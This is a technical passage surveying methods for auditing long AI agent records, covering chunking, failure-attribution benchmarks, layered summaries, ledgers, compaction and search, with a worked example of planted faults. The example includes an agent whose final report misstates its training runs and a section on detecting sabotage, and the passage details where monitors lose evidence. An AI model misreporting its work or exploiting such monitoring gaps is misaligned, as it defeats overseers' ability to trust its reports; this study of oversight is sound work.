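| Task | GPT-4o mini, one reading | GPT-4o mini, chunks | Llama 3.1 70B, one reading | Llama 3.1 70B, chunks |
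|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a value by its key | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Finding the Kth smallest or largest number | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Open questions | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summarizing | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Naming a masked character in a script | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Both models did better at finding a number with chunks than the stronger GPT-4o, which scored 0.33 in one reading. Chunking didn't help with identifying the masked character, whose identity depends on conversations throughout the script. Llama's score on that task rose from 0.04 with the smallest chunks to 0.17 with the largest.

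These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of chunking, because they use the best chunk size, which is known only after trying them all. A poorly chosen size can be worse than not chunking. With 1,000-token chunks, Llama scored 0.44 on open questions, compared with 0.56 when it read the whole text at once. Its best size ranged from 4,000 tokens on multiple-choice questions to 64,000 on the masked-character task. Trying each size on five documents was usually enough to find one that performed best or nearly so. An audit team could run the same kind of trial on a few records with planted faults.

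The models in the table date from 2024, and single readings have improved a great deal since then. More recently, Deng and colleagues tested how well a system using GLM-5.2 could find the step where a failed run went wrong. It identified the exact step in 52.7% of runs when it divided long runs into chunks, and in 44.6% without chunking. The correct step was among its final candidates in 83.2% of runs with chunking and 75.0% without. This suggests that chunking still helps some current models, at least when each reader also gets summaries of the other chunks. GPT-5.4 also scored much higher on TRAIL when it assessed steps separately, which supports the same conclusion.

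### Reading in order or by halves

A system can also read pieces in sequence and use each answer to decide what to read next. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduces Who&When, a collection of 184 failed multi-agent runs, and compares three reading orders on it. The collection has 126 runs with at most ten steps and 58 longer runs with up to 130. Human annotators marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure.

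In the all-at-once order, the model reads the whole log and names the agent and step responsible for the mistake. In the step-by-step order, it reads one new step at a time and stops at the first one it labels a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, receives only that half, and repeats this until one step is left. The table gives GPT-4o's results when it wasn't given the correct answer to the agents' task.

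| Reading order | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, longer logs | Right step, short logs | Right step, longer logs | Tokens per longer log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 34,659 |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% | – |

Reading the whole log at once was clearly best for naming the agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this requires comparing the behaviour of several agents, while finding the exact step benefits from a narrower view. They also combined the two methods, first naming the agent from the whole log and then checking only that agent's steps one by one. This raised step accuracy on the longer logs to 12.3%, but used 149,177 tokens per log.

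Both sequential orders become more likely to fail as the log grows. If a step-by-step reader wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it has an 8% chance of reaching step 50. A binary search over 128 steps needs seven correct choices in a row, so at 80% accuracy per choice it succeeds 21% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that step accuracy approached zero for all three orders on logs of 93 to 130 steps.

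The differences in step accuracy are small, given how few logs the collection contains. *StepFinder* (2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o and measured how much the results varied. On the longer logs, all at once scored 2.9%, step by step 7.5% and binary search 6.3%, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 2.6 points. Random guessing scored 4.6%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

Deng and colleagues ran all three orders with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, and the ranges below cover the three models. According to *ReCast* (2026), the larger benchmark Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run. Deng and colleagues used 300 of them.

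| Reading order | Who&When, exact step | Who&When, within one step | Who&When Pro, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 14.7–17.9% | 46.2–46.7% | 68.3–71.7% |
| Step by step | 22.3–27.2% | 41.3–41.8% | 66.0–71.7% |
| Binary search | 31.5–37.5% | 44.6–49.5% | 64.3–70.3% |

Binary search is now well ahead at finding the exact faulty step in Who&When, but most of its lead disappears when answers one step away also count. Models that read everything at once often miss by exactly one step, perhaps partly because they miscount. Such a miss would matter little to an auditor that rereads the steps around each suspected fault.

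The three orders score almost the same on Who&When Pro. High scores on it are weak evidence that a model can link distant steps, because *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that predictors that don't compare steps could match or beat GPT-4.1 on it.

Newer commercial models do better on the original collection. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic named the right step in 43% to 52% of short logs and 25% to 39% of longer ones. The scores on longer logs are all multiples of 1/28, so they apparently come from only 28 logs. Zheng and colleagues also tested seven small open-weight models with three ways of prompting, and none was consistently best.

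Most of these logs would fit into a single chunk of a research record. Raj and colleagues report a median length of 2,400 tokens for the short ones. The results are therefore more useful for deciding how to read one chunk than how to divide a long record.

The sequential orders are designed to find one mistake, so an auditor would also have to adapt them. A step-by-step reader that stopped at fault A would never reach the evaluation script, and a binary search discards half of the record at its first choice, along with any faults in that half.

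### Thirty chunks of the bird-sound record

Suppose a program cuts the bird-sound record into 30 chunks of 20,000 tokens. Two facts at random places fall in the same chunk about 1 time in 30, and three facts about 1 time in 900. Related steps are not placed at random, and many are next to each other, but a script and a later edit to it can be almost any distance apart.

Each reader can also raise a false alarm. If each reader wrongly flags a sound chunk with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 sound chunks is 1 − (1 − f)³⁰.

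| False alarm rate per chunk | Chance of at least one in 30 chunks |
|---|---|
| 0.35% | 10% |
| 1% | 26% |
| 2% | 45% |
| 5% | 79% |
| 10% | 96% |

At a rate of 2%, a sound record would produce 0.6 false alarms on average. Like missed runs, false alarms probably cluster, since the same harmless warning may appear in many logs. A larger share of sound records would then have no false alarms, but some would have many, and the average would still be 0.6.

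The aggregator can remove some false alarms by checking them against the record. Liang and colleagues instruct their final judge to read the passage around every proposed error before ruling on it. If such a check dismissed four out of five false alarms, the rate would fall from 2% to 0.4% per chunk, and the chance of at least one false alarm would fall from 45% to 11%. The check might also dismiss some real faults, and it does little to catch faults that no reader noticed.

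Chunking makes fault A easier to find. The warning makes up about 0.1% of chunk 16, compared with 0.004% of the full record, and the chunk contains only a few of the 48 training logs that could distract the reader from it. But the code that uses validation scores to decide when to stop may be in another chunk, so the reader may not see why the warning matters. If the reader is instructed to report every missing or substituted data file, whether or not it seems to matter, the aggregator can make that judgement instead.

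Fault B gets harder to find because the evidence is split across chunks. If the steps and training runs are spread fairly evenly, the original split script is in chunk 1, the change of seed in chunk 4 and the evaluation script around chunk 19. Each reader sees reasonable code. If the readers are told to report problems, the aggregator receives nothing about the seeds and is likely to conclude that the evaluation is sound.

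To find the leak, the readers have to report every command or edit that splits or loads data, even when it looks harmless, with its step number, file names and seed. The aggregator can then put these in order and compare the split that produced the training data with the one in the evaluation script. But whoever writes the readers' instructions has to know in advance that data splits matter. If the readers were told to report every setting that might matter, they would return far more text, and the aggregator would also have a long input to read.

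Fault C can't be found by readers who look only for errors, because every training log is accurate. Asking each reader how many runs its chunk contains is not enough either, since two readers may count the same run if a cut falls inside its log. As with the second-smallest number, each reader has to return something that the aggregator can combine without losing information. An instruction that does this is:

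> List every training run that appears in this chunk. For each, give the run number, the step where it starts, and its final score or reason for stopping. Mark any run whose log begins before this chunk or continues after it.

The aggregator can use the run numbers and marks to join the two halves of a divided log, remove duplicates and compare the list with the 5 runs in the report. A list of 48 runs at about 40 tokens each takes fewer than 2,000 tokens. If the agent numbered its runs in order, a run that a reader missed leaves a gap in the list, and the aggregator can send that part of the record back for another reading. This check doesn't catch a missed run at the end or one that the agent never numbered.

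## Summarizing the record in layers

Hierarchical summarization produces a shorter version of the record, which the auditor reads in place of the original, whereas the readers in a chunked audit return findings about one question. A team can reuse one summary across many audits, but any fact the summary leaves out is missing from all of them.

### From 600,000 tokens to 6,000

Suppose each summary is a tenth as long as the text it replaces. For the bird-sound record, the procedure is then:

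1. A program cuts the record into 30 chunks of 20,000 tokens.
2. A model summarizes each chunk in 2,000 tokens, for a total of 60,000.
3. The program joins the summaries in order and cuts the result into three pieces of 20,000 tokens.
4. A model summarizes each piece in 2,000 tokens, which leaves 6,000.
5. The auditor reads the 6,000 tokens and gives its verdict.

Before the auditor starts, the models read 660,000 tokens, only 10% more than the record itself, and write 66,000. The 60,000 tokens from step 2 fit in a 200,000-token window, so the auditor could skip the second layer. A second layer is more useful for comparing many runs in one reading, or for a record of 6 million tokens, which one layer cuts only to 600,000.

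Each layer of summarization can lose details. If a detail survives each layer independently with probability s, it survives L layers with probability sᴸ. For example, a detail with an 80% chance of surviving each layer has a 64% chance of surviving two. The chances fall much faster when finding a fault requires several details, because all of them must survive.

| Chance of surviving one layer | One detail after two layers | All of 3 details | All of 48 details |
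|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 26% | practically 0% |
| 90% | 81% | 53% | 0.004% |
| 95% | 90% | 74% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 98% | 94% | 38% |

The layers are not really independent, since a detail that the first summary presents as important will probably be kept in the second. But 80% is optimistic for a detail that nothing in the record marks as important. A summarizer that picked lines at random would keep a given line 10% of the time at the first layer and 1% of the time after both.

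The warning that reveals fault A is such a detail. Chunk 16 holds about three training logs, so the summarizer has roughly 600 tokens for each, which leaves room for a 25-token warning. But the usual instruction to keep the key facts doesn't mention the auditor's later question about data leakage, and run 22 continues normally after the warning. The summary will probably give the run's settings and its final "validation accuracy" and omit the warning. The second layer may reduce all 48 runs to one sentence that gives their number and the range of their scores. That sentence would expose the false claim in fault C but contain no sign of fault A.

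If a faulty run and a sound run have identical summaries, an auditor that reads only the summaries cannot tell them apart, though it may still flag many of the faulty runs. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in simulated customer-support runs and showed a model only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the model flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the corresponding sound runs equally often because its input was the same. When told to check each step, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of 100 sound runs.

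Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting paired discrimination, the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share flagged among the sound runs they came from. A team could test its summaries this way by planting the warning in a copy of a sound record, summarizing both versions and giving the auditor both summaries.

### What any summary must lose

A better model might keep the warning, but any model will lose some information. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) studies the case in which an agent replaces its history with a shorter text before the next question arrives. An auditor's summarizer also has to shorten the record before the auditor's next question arrives.

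The proof relies on a standard problem in computer science, in which Alice holds some data, Bob holds a question about it, and Alice may send Bob a single message. The problem's one-way communication complexity is the length of the shortest message that lets Bob answer within a given error rate. A summarizer plays Alice's role by turning data into a message, and an auditor plays Bob's by using the message to answer a question. The shortest adequate summary is therefore the same length as the shortest adequate message, and known results about messages apply to summaries.

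A simple case shows why a summary has a minimum length. Suppose a record contains m unrelated yes-or-no facts, and the auditor may need any of them. The facts can take 2ᵐ combinations. If two combinations produced the same summary, an auditor who saw only the summary would give the same answers for both, and at least one answer would be wrong for one of them. The summary therefore needs at least m bits, unless the summarizer can rule out some questions in advance.

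Rare exceptions take up much less space. Naming one odd training run out of 48 takes fewer than 6 bits, so keeping fault A in the summary would add very little to its length. But the record contains thousands of other facts that would each add just as little, and the summarizer has no information about which of them the auditor will need.

*The risk of KV cache compression* (2026) makes a similar distinction for the keys and values that a model stores while reading. It derives separate lower bounds on the loss for compression that uses the query and compression that doesn't.

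Tirmazi and colleagues also compare free writing with selection, in which a program keeps some items unchanged and deletes the rest. In their example, recording an arbitrary subset of n items takes n bits with free writing but up to n log₂ n bits with selection. For 64 items, that is 64 bits versus up to 384. Selection does have an advantage for an auditor, because the items it keeps stay word for word.

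In one experiment comparing a deployed system with the theoretical minimum, Claude Opus 4.8 received a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens long, and Anthropic's compaction service replaced the list with a summary. The instructions said that every later question would ask whether a given address had been on the list. With the full list in its input, the model got 2% of these questions wrong. With only the summary, it got 50.5% to 55.5% wrong in three trials, no better than guessing. A Bloom filter of the same size, a compact data structure that records which items are in a set, would get about a third wrong.

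This test was extreme, since the summaries kept only about 0.2% of the characters. The model couldn't fit the whole list, so it described the kinds of address on it, such as fake payment pages and sites about hockey in Montreal. A summary of 48 training logs could still go wrong in the same way, by describing a typical log well and leaving out the one that differs.

### What twelve models kept

The theory doesn't show how well models summarize ordinary agent records. The *CompAct-Bench* study by Chen and colleagues measures this by having an agent continue its work from a summary. For each of 200 tasks that their agent had solved in all three screening runs, they took one successful run and stopped it a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Twelve models each summarized the history up to that point, aiming for 10% of its length in characters. The researchers controlled the length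 by asking for revisions, and 86.7% of the summaries ended within 3% of the target.

A fixed agent then received the task and the summary and continued from the files as they stood at the stopping point. It made three attempts with each summary, using at most as many further actions as the original run had needed. On average, 56.7% of attempts succeeded. The success rate was highest with summaries by Claude Opus 5 (68.5%), followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash (65.5%), and lowest with those by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro (46.0%).

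The next table gives the average success rate across the twelve models. It also shows how the agent did on two kinds of task when it had neither the history nor a summary.

| Kind of task | Stopped at 25% | Stopped at 50% | Stopped at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, with summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Web research, without | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Software repair, with summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
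| Software repair, without | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Office tasks, with summary | 27.1% | 41.7% | 26.0% |

When the agent was stopped later, web research got harder and software repair got easier, although both had a longer history to summarize. This is probably because a web research agent's findings exist only in its history, while a coding agent's edits are also on disk. Software repair succeeded in 86.9% of attempts when the agent had edited a file before the stop, and in 53.0% when it had not.

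Within each kind of task, the length of the history had almost no correlation with success. With one history of 145 rounds and about 700,000 characters, mostly fruitless searches, attempts succeeded about 92% of the time. Another history had only seven rounds, but nearly all of them contained evidence the agent still needed, and every attempt failed.

The summary may not have caused every failure. In more than nine in ten failed attempts, the agent ran out of actions, and it might sometimes have run out even with the full history.

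*CompAct-Bench* measures how well an agent continues a task, so the 56.7% doesn't estimate what share of faults an auditor would find. Unlike the agent, an auditor who has only the summary can't repeat a search or reopen a file to recover missing information. A summary written to help an agent continue may also reasonably leave out a warning the agent ignored, which could be what the auditor is looking for.

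Chen and colleagues also examined the summaries directly, which is more relevant to auditing. They had GPT-5.6-Sol list the information needed to continue each task, an average of 27.9 items, and then look for each item in the summaries. The model classified 69.1% of the items as preserved, 25.3% as omitted and 5.6% as distorted. Some omitted items were still in the task description, which the agent received separately. If a second layer of summaries preserved items at the same rate, about 48% would survive both.

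### Omission and distortion

A careful auditor may notice when a summary omits something and find it in the original record. A distortion is harder to catch because it replaces a fact with a false statement, which gives the auditor no reason to look further.

In the seven-round history, the agent was looking for the name of a yacht that a seabird had attacked. The right name, Seeker 1, had appeared twice in its search results, among pages that the agent had correctly identified as spam. Nine of the twelve summaries omitted the name, and the other three treated it as part of the spam. No agent then searched for it. This is the *CompAct-Bench* case most like fault A, because the crucial detail was among material that looked safe to discard.

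In another task, the agent had to find a school with a Latin name, formed in the 1990s by merging a girls' school with a boys' school. Just before the stop, it found Emmanuel College, which was formed by such a merger but has a Hebrew name. The original agent didn't accept this match and kept searching. But one summary listed the college under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent that received it submitted a wrong answer after two actions. Every summary also treated the school's town as a gold-rush town, an assumption from the agent's own searches, not the question.

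A summary can also keep a fact but lose the conclusion that the agent drew from it, and counting preserved facts would not reveal this loss. In a third task, the agent rejected an article because it had eight authors and the question required seven. All twelve summaries mentioned the eight authors. Four presented the mismatch without suggesting another look at the article, and the agent succeeded with all of them. The other eight left open the possibility that the article was right, and with five of those the agent used up all 39 actions.

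An auditor's summarizer should therefore record the status of each claim as well as its content. If it shortens "the agent assumed that the test set was separate (step 610)" to "the test set was separate," the auditor can't see that the claim still needs checking.

### Keeping several levels of detail

A system can avoid relying on one short summary by keeping several versions of each step at different levels of detail. TrajDebug, Qi and colleagues' system for finding the step where a failed run went wrong, keeps three. The high-detail version contains the original instruction, action and response, with the relevant parts of the agent's reasoning. The medium-detail version summarizes what the agent intended, what it did and what changed. The low-detail version records only rough progress, important names and unfinished commitments.

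To check a step, TrajDebug reads that step and the task instructions in high detail, the two preceding steps in medium detail, and everything earlier in low detail. This keeps each reading short, but the total across all steps can still be large. If the low-detail versions of steps in the bird-sound record averaged 20 tokens, the low-detail history for the last of its 900 steps would be about 18,000 tokens, and the low-detail histories for all 900 checks would total about 8 million tokens.

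TrajDebug also has to support every error with two verbatim quotations. One shows the mistaken statement or action in the step under inspection, and the other shows what it conflicts with, such as a task requirement or an earlier result. If the model can't supply both, TrajDebug discards the error. This guards against invented evidence because a program can easily check that a quotation appears in the record, although it is harder for a program to check that the two quotations conflict.

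The rule also doesn't help if the model never identifies a possible error. To report fault B, the model would have to quote both the change to seed 19 at step 210 and the use of seed 7 at step 610. But by step 610 it has only a low-detail version of the change, which might read "rebalanced the data split" without mentioning a seed. TrajDebug can fetch a more detailed version, but something must first prompt the model to retrieve it.

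Qi and colleagues tested how much each part of the system contributes by removing it.

| Version of TrajDebug | Customer service | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 52.75% | 24.41% | 38.58% |
| Truncation instead of compression | 20.00% | 15.12% | 17.56% |
| No quotation-backed error detection | 46.25% | 20.93% | 33.59% |
| No check on whether errors were repaired | 46.25% | 16.28% | 31.27% |
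| None of these parts | 42.75% | 17.44% | 30.10% |

Replacing the three levels with truncation caused by far the largest drop, from 38.58% to 17.56%. No version in the table read the whole run, so this result doesn't show that compressed steps are better than the full text. The drop may also partly reflect the system's design, since a single prompt with truncated text and none of the system's special parts scored 30.10%. A system that checks each step for conflicts and requires quotations may be hurt more by missing text than a simple prompt is.

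*TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler structure to analyse failed agent runs. A program first turns the trajectory into a table with one row per round and columns for the agent's thought, its action and the response. A model then shortens any entry longer than 100 words or 1,000 characters. A second model diagnoses each run from its table, and a third combines the diagnoses of many runs into a report.

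Because the table keeps a row for every round, no command disappears entirely. In the bird-sound record, the one-line change of seed would be short enough to keep verbatim. The log of run 22, at around 6,000 tokens, would have to be shortened, so the warning could still be lost. The table would have 300 rows and come to about 225,000 tokens if every entry took up the full 1,000 characters.

Yang and colleagues tested TraceSIR on 150 failed runs, 50 each from web research, customer service and software repair. For each group, TraceSIR and the coding agent Claude Code each wrote two reports, one with each of two underlying models. Experts who didn't know which system had written a report rated its structure, error analysis, root causes, suggestions and general usefulness. The experts scored TraceSIR's reports an average of 9.7 points out of 100 higher than Claude Code's, and GPT-5 scored them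 7.5 points higher.

These scores measure the quality of the reports, not the share of known faults that the system found. A clear, well-supported report could still miss most of the errors. The comparison also uses only 12 reports, and the two systems differ in much more than how they shorten the runs.

### Auditing from a summary or from the record

Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) compared auditing from summaries with rereading the original trajectories in *Write Once, Check Many*. In their system, one model reads each trajectory once and writes a "ledger", a factual account of what the agent did, without knowing which rules an auditor will later apply. A second model then receives the ledger and one rule, such as a ban on emailing any address the user didn't mention, and scores how likely it is that the agent broke the rule.

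Both models were Gemma-4-12B, and the narrative ledgers had a target length of about 1,100 tokens. The main test used 900 trajectories, with median lengths between 3,600 and 27,800 tokens, and a smaller test used 159 runs in which agents operated a computer. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a rule-breaking run scores higher than one that follows the rule (0.5 for random guessing).

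| What the auditor checked | From the ledger | From the full trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions, office tasks | 0.889 | 0.884 |
| Combinations of facts, office tasks | 0.777 | 0.703 |
| Single actions, customer service | 0.938 | 0.830 |
| The same rules in plainer words, customer service | 0.920 | 0.769 |
| Sabotage, computer use | 0.770 | 0.896 |

Nagarajan and colleagues found that the ledger was significantly better on four of eight sets of rules, with no significant difference on the other four. Checking eight rules on an office trajectory took about 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger, including the tokens used to write it, and 240,000 by rereading. A summary can therefore be a good basis for an audit even if its writer did not know the question, at least when the question is about actions the writer was told to record.

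The ledger probably has an advantage partly because a 12-billion-parameter model uses long inputs poorly. When the model that reread the trajectory listed the relevant actions first, its score was no longer significantly different from the ledger's. A stronger model may not need that help. Most of the gain on combinations of facts also came from one rule about email recipients.

The computer-use result is more relevant to research records. In the computer-use trajectories, the evidence was often in file contents and command output, which made up most of the text, and the ledgers left much of it out. Fault A is also in command output. Ledgers also did worse on rules about message content. On customer-service rules that required counting orders or adding up amounts, a larger model rereading the trajectory scored 0.080 higher than the ledger.

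The ledger's format affected how much detail it kept. In narrative ledgers, 71% of the actions checked appeared with their recipient, amount or file, compared with 30% in ledgers with seven fixed sections. One fixed-section ledger reduced ten purchases to one line and lost an amount that a spending rule depended on. An auditor investigating fault C would have the same problem if a summary reduced 48 training runs to one line.

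Nagarajan and colleagues advise keeping the original trajectories and having a person review them before any serious decision. They didn't test agents that try to keep evidence out of the ledger. Their trajectories were also far shorter than the bird-sound record and went through only one layer of summarizing.

### When the agent has already summarized its own work

A long record may already contain summaries written by the agent under audit. Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code compact their history when it approaches the context window limit, then continue from the shorter text. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that each later compaction summarizes a history that includes the earlier summaries, so errors and omissions can carry over. Codex displays a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

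Suppose the bird-sound agent compacted its history at step 500. Its summary includes the original split script with seed 7 but leaves out the change to seed 19. At step 610, the agent relies on this summary to write the evaluation script, so it uses seed 7 and introduces fault B. An auditor who trusts the same summary will see seed 7 in both places and conclude that the evaluation is sound.

Layered summarization makes this mistake more likely. The agent's summary is short and made up of facts that seem important, so the auditor's summarizer will probably keep much of it. The edit at step 210 is one line among many, and either layer could drop it. If the agent compacts its history four times and repeats the claim each time, the record contains the claim four times and the edit only once. A model may wrongly treat the repetitions as independent evidence.

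An auditor should therefore ask for the full transcript, which agents often keep in storage after compaction, and have a program mark every summary that the agent wrote. The auditor can then check these summaries in the same way as the claims in the final report. The procedure from *CompAct-Bench* would also work here. A model lists the important facts in the original history without seeing the agent's summary, then checks whether the summary contains each one.

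The agent's summaries should still stay in the record, because they show what the agent knew when it made later decisions. An auditor who compared step 610 only with the full history might conclude that the agent had ignored its own change of seed, but that change was no longer in the text the agent could see.

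## Searching the record instead of reading it

An auditing model can search the record for passages that seem relevant to a question and read them in their original wording. Summarizing, by contrast, means choosing what to keep before the question is asked. Searching requires little reading per question and leaves the record intact, so a later search can still find what an earlier one missed. But the auditor never sees text that no search returns.

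### Three ways to search

The simplest method is keyword search. The command-line program grep prints every line that contains a given string or pattern. BM25, a standard ranking formula, scores whole passages by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. The weight of a word is

ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5))

where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. If each of the 900 steps in the bird-sound record is a passage, a word that appears in one step has a weight of 6.4, and a word that appears in 100 steps has a weight of 2.2.

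Similarity search can match passages that share no words with the query. A model turns the query and every passage into vectors, and a program ranks the passages by the cosine of the angle between each passage's vector and the query's, u·v/(|u||v|). A query about data leakage could match a line about a replaced file. But one vector has to represent a whole passage. The warning that reveals fault A is 25 tokens in a log of about 6,000, so the vector for that log will be almost the same as those of the other 47. Cutting the record into 200-token passages would make the warning an eighth of its passage, but there would be 3,000 passages to rank.

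An auditing model can also run its own searches. The record is stored on disk as ordinary files, and the model searches them from a command line, reads the results and decides what to look for next. It can also write short programs. Coding agents such as Claude Code work this way.

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and Lumer, 2026) compared grep with similarity search on 116 questions about long chat histories. Grep was generally more accurate, but scores depended strongly on which agent program ran the search, even when the data were the same. Grep's advantage may not carry over to auditing, because questions about a conversation often contain a name or an event to search for, while an auditor told to find anything wrong has no such starting point.

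Irrelevant search results can make an agent perform worse. In *CodeGrep*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the same coding agent files chosen by three search systems. The agent performed worse with files from BM25, which had a precision of 0.375, than with no help. Files from a Jina system with a precision of 0.445 made no difference. The researchers' own trained searcher, with a precision of 0.677, cut the tokens used on solved problems by 19%, but the share of problems solved rose only from 25.8% to 27.0%.

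### What a search cannot return

An auditor searching the record has to guess the wording of a fault. If the warning in run 22 reads "val.csv missing, using test.csv", searches for "leak", "error" and "not found" would all miss it.

It is even harder to search for events that never happened. If the agent never checked whether the training and test recordings overlapped, no line in the log records that. A search for the check returns nothing, but it would also return nothing if the agent had done the check under another name. An auditor can reduce this doubt by first testing the query on something it knows is in the log. For example, a pattern meant to find every training run should at least find the 5 runs in the report.

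Search is also poorly suited to questions whose answers depend on every item. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of such questions. One half uses short texts strung together, such as phone messages that may be spam, with questions about how many belong to each category or how the mix changed after a certain date. The other half uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, with questions such as how many dice rolls an episode contains.

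On the short texts, GPT-5's score fell from 85.6 out of 100 at 8,000 tokens to 46.4 at 128,000, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 90.9 to 62.4. Labeling every text with its correct category raised the scores of four models by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty was picking out the relevant items and counting them. These are 2025 models, and newer ones probably score higher. Numerical answers earn partial credit, with the score multiplied by 0.75 for each unit of error, so an auditor that counted 45 training runs instead of 48 would still get 0.42 of a point.

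Bertsch and colleagues then gave GPT-5 keyword search and the ability to run code, instead of the whole transcript. Its score fell by 16.2 points on single episodes, from 58.7 when it read the transcript, and by 17.7 points on pairs of episodes. The system could take at most five steps, so this is stronger evidence against a quick search than against a longer one.

### Recursive Language Models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let a model combine searching and reading as it sees fit. In their design, the main model never loads the full text. A program stores the text as a variable in a Python session, and the model writes code to examine it:

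```
P ← the record, stored as a variable
history ← length of P, its first lines, how to access it
repeat
    code ← model(history)
    run code   (it may print parts of P or call a model on them)
    history ← history + code + a short preview of the output
until the code has set Final
return Final
```

Only a preview of each output enters the history, so a search with 10,000 matches can't fill the context window. The code can also call a model inside a loop. For example, it could send each of the 48 training logs to a separate call with the question "Which file did this run load for validation?" and store the answers in a list. An ordinary agent has to write out each request itself, which limits it to a few.

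The recursion depth determines what the code can call. At depth 0, it can't call a model. At depth 1, it can call an ordinary model, and at greater depths, the called model can run the same procedure on its own piece of text.

The table gives scores out of 100 and the average cost per task. In every row but the last, GPT-5 was the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini was used for the calls. The last row is Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.1.

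| Method | Code questions, 23K–4.2M tokens | Questions across 1,000 documents, 6M–11M | Labelling and counting (OOLONG), 131K | Finding all matching pairs, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Repeated summarizing | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
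| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |
| Claude Code, text in a file | 62.0 ($1.25) | 84.0 ($2.03) | 48.0 ($0.98) | 6.5 ($2.99) |

On the first two tasks, most of the gain came from moving the text out of the prompt, and recursion added little. GPT-5's context window holds 272,000 tokens, so many of these inputs didn't fit. On the document questions, depth 0, which uses no recursion, scored 88.0, and OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent running on GPT-5, scored 94.0 with the text in a file.

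Recursion mattered when the answer depended on every item. At depth 0 the system scored 36.0 on labelling and counting, worse than GPT-5 reading the same text directly, because it had to label items by keyword rules. With model calls it scored 56.0, 12 points above direct reading, but the test has only 50 questions, so that lead is about six questions. The pairs test has only 20 questions, but the gap on it is very large. Of the four tasks, the pairs test is also the most like fault B, because the answer depends on how two items relate.

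Zhang and colleagues weakened the summarizing baseline by using a small model, GPT-5-nano, to write its summaries. Costs vary a lot. The median recursive run was cheaper than the median direct reading, but a few runs in which the model had trouble finding an answer pushed the average above it. At depth 2, the labelling and counting task cost $1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25. With Qwen3-Coder as the main model, going from depth 1 to depth 2 lowered the score on that task from 48.0 to 26.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to syntax errors in the model's code, which spread to the calls it makes. With their first prompt, Qwen3-Coder also made thousands of calls on basic tasks, until they added a warning.

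A recursive auditor can still leave text unread. Zhang and colleagues estimate that passing all the documents through GPT-5-mini would have cost $1.50 to $2.75 per question, while the depth-1 system cost $0.99, so it must often have skipped much of the text. That is sensible when one document holds the answer, but risky when an auditor must confirm that nothing is wrong.

### Methods built for agent records

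*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) first picks the step where a failed run went wrong, then diagnoses the error from that step alone. A program represents each step by its words and by fragments of three to five characters, which preserve details such as tool names and error codes. It learns weights from labelled failures that rank the faulty step above the others in the same run. The method uses no language model and takes about 9 milliseconds per run.

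On 6,257 of the inserted errors in Who&When Pro, RecordRoute found the exact step 90.9% of the time. On failures that arose naturally, it did much worse:

| Collection | Failed runs | Average steps | RecordRoute, exact step | BM25, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceElephant | 218 | 27 | 27.1% | 7.8% |
| CatchBench | 126 | 9 | 37.5% | 12.7% |

The high score on inserted errors probably says more about the errors than about the method. When Duan and colleagues removed the task description and masked the content words, RecordRoute still found 86.8% of the inserted errors, which suggests that insertion leaves marks in the form of the text. On runs from agent programs that it hadn't trained on, it found 49.0%, while always choosing the last step would have found 49.4%. (Averaging over the eight programs instead of over runs gives 55% against 29%.)

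The results for the second stage are more encouraging. With the chosen step held fixed, RecordRoute got the agent, step and type of error all correct in 77.5% of runs when it diagnosed from that step's text, and in 69.3% when it diagnosed from the full run. A short list of candidate steps may also be more useful to an auditor than a single answer. On CatchBench, RecordRoute's top three included the faulty step in 77.8% of runs, compared with 65.9% for BM25.

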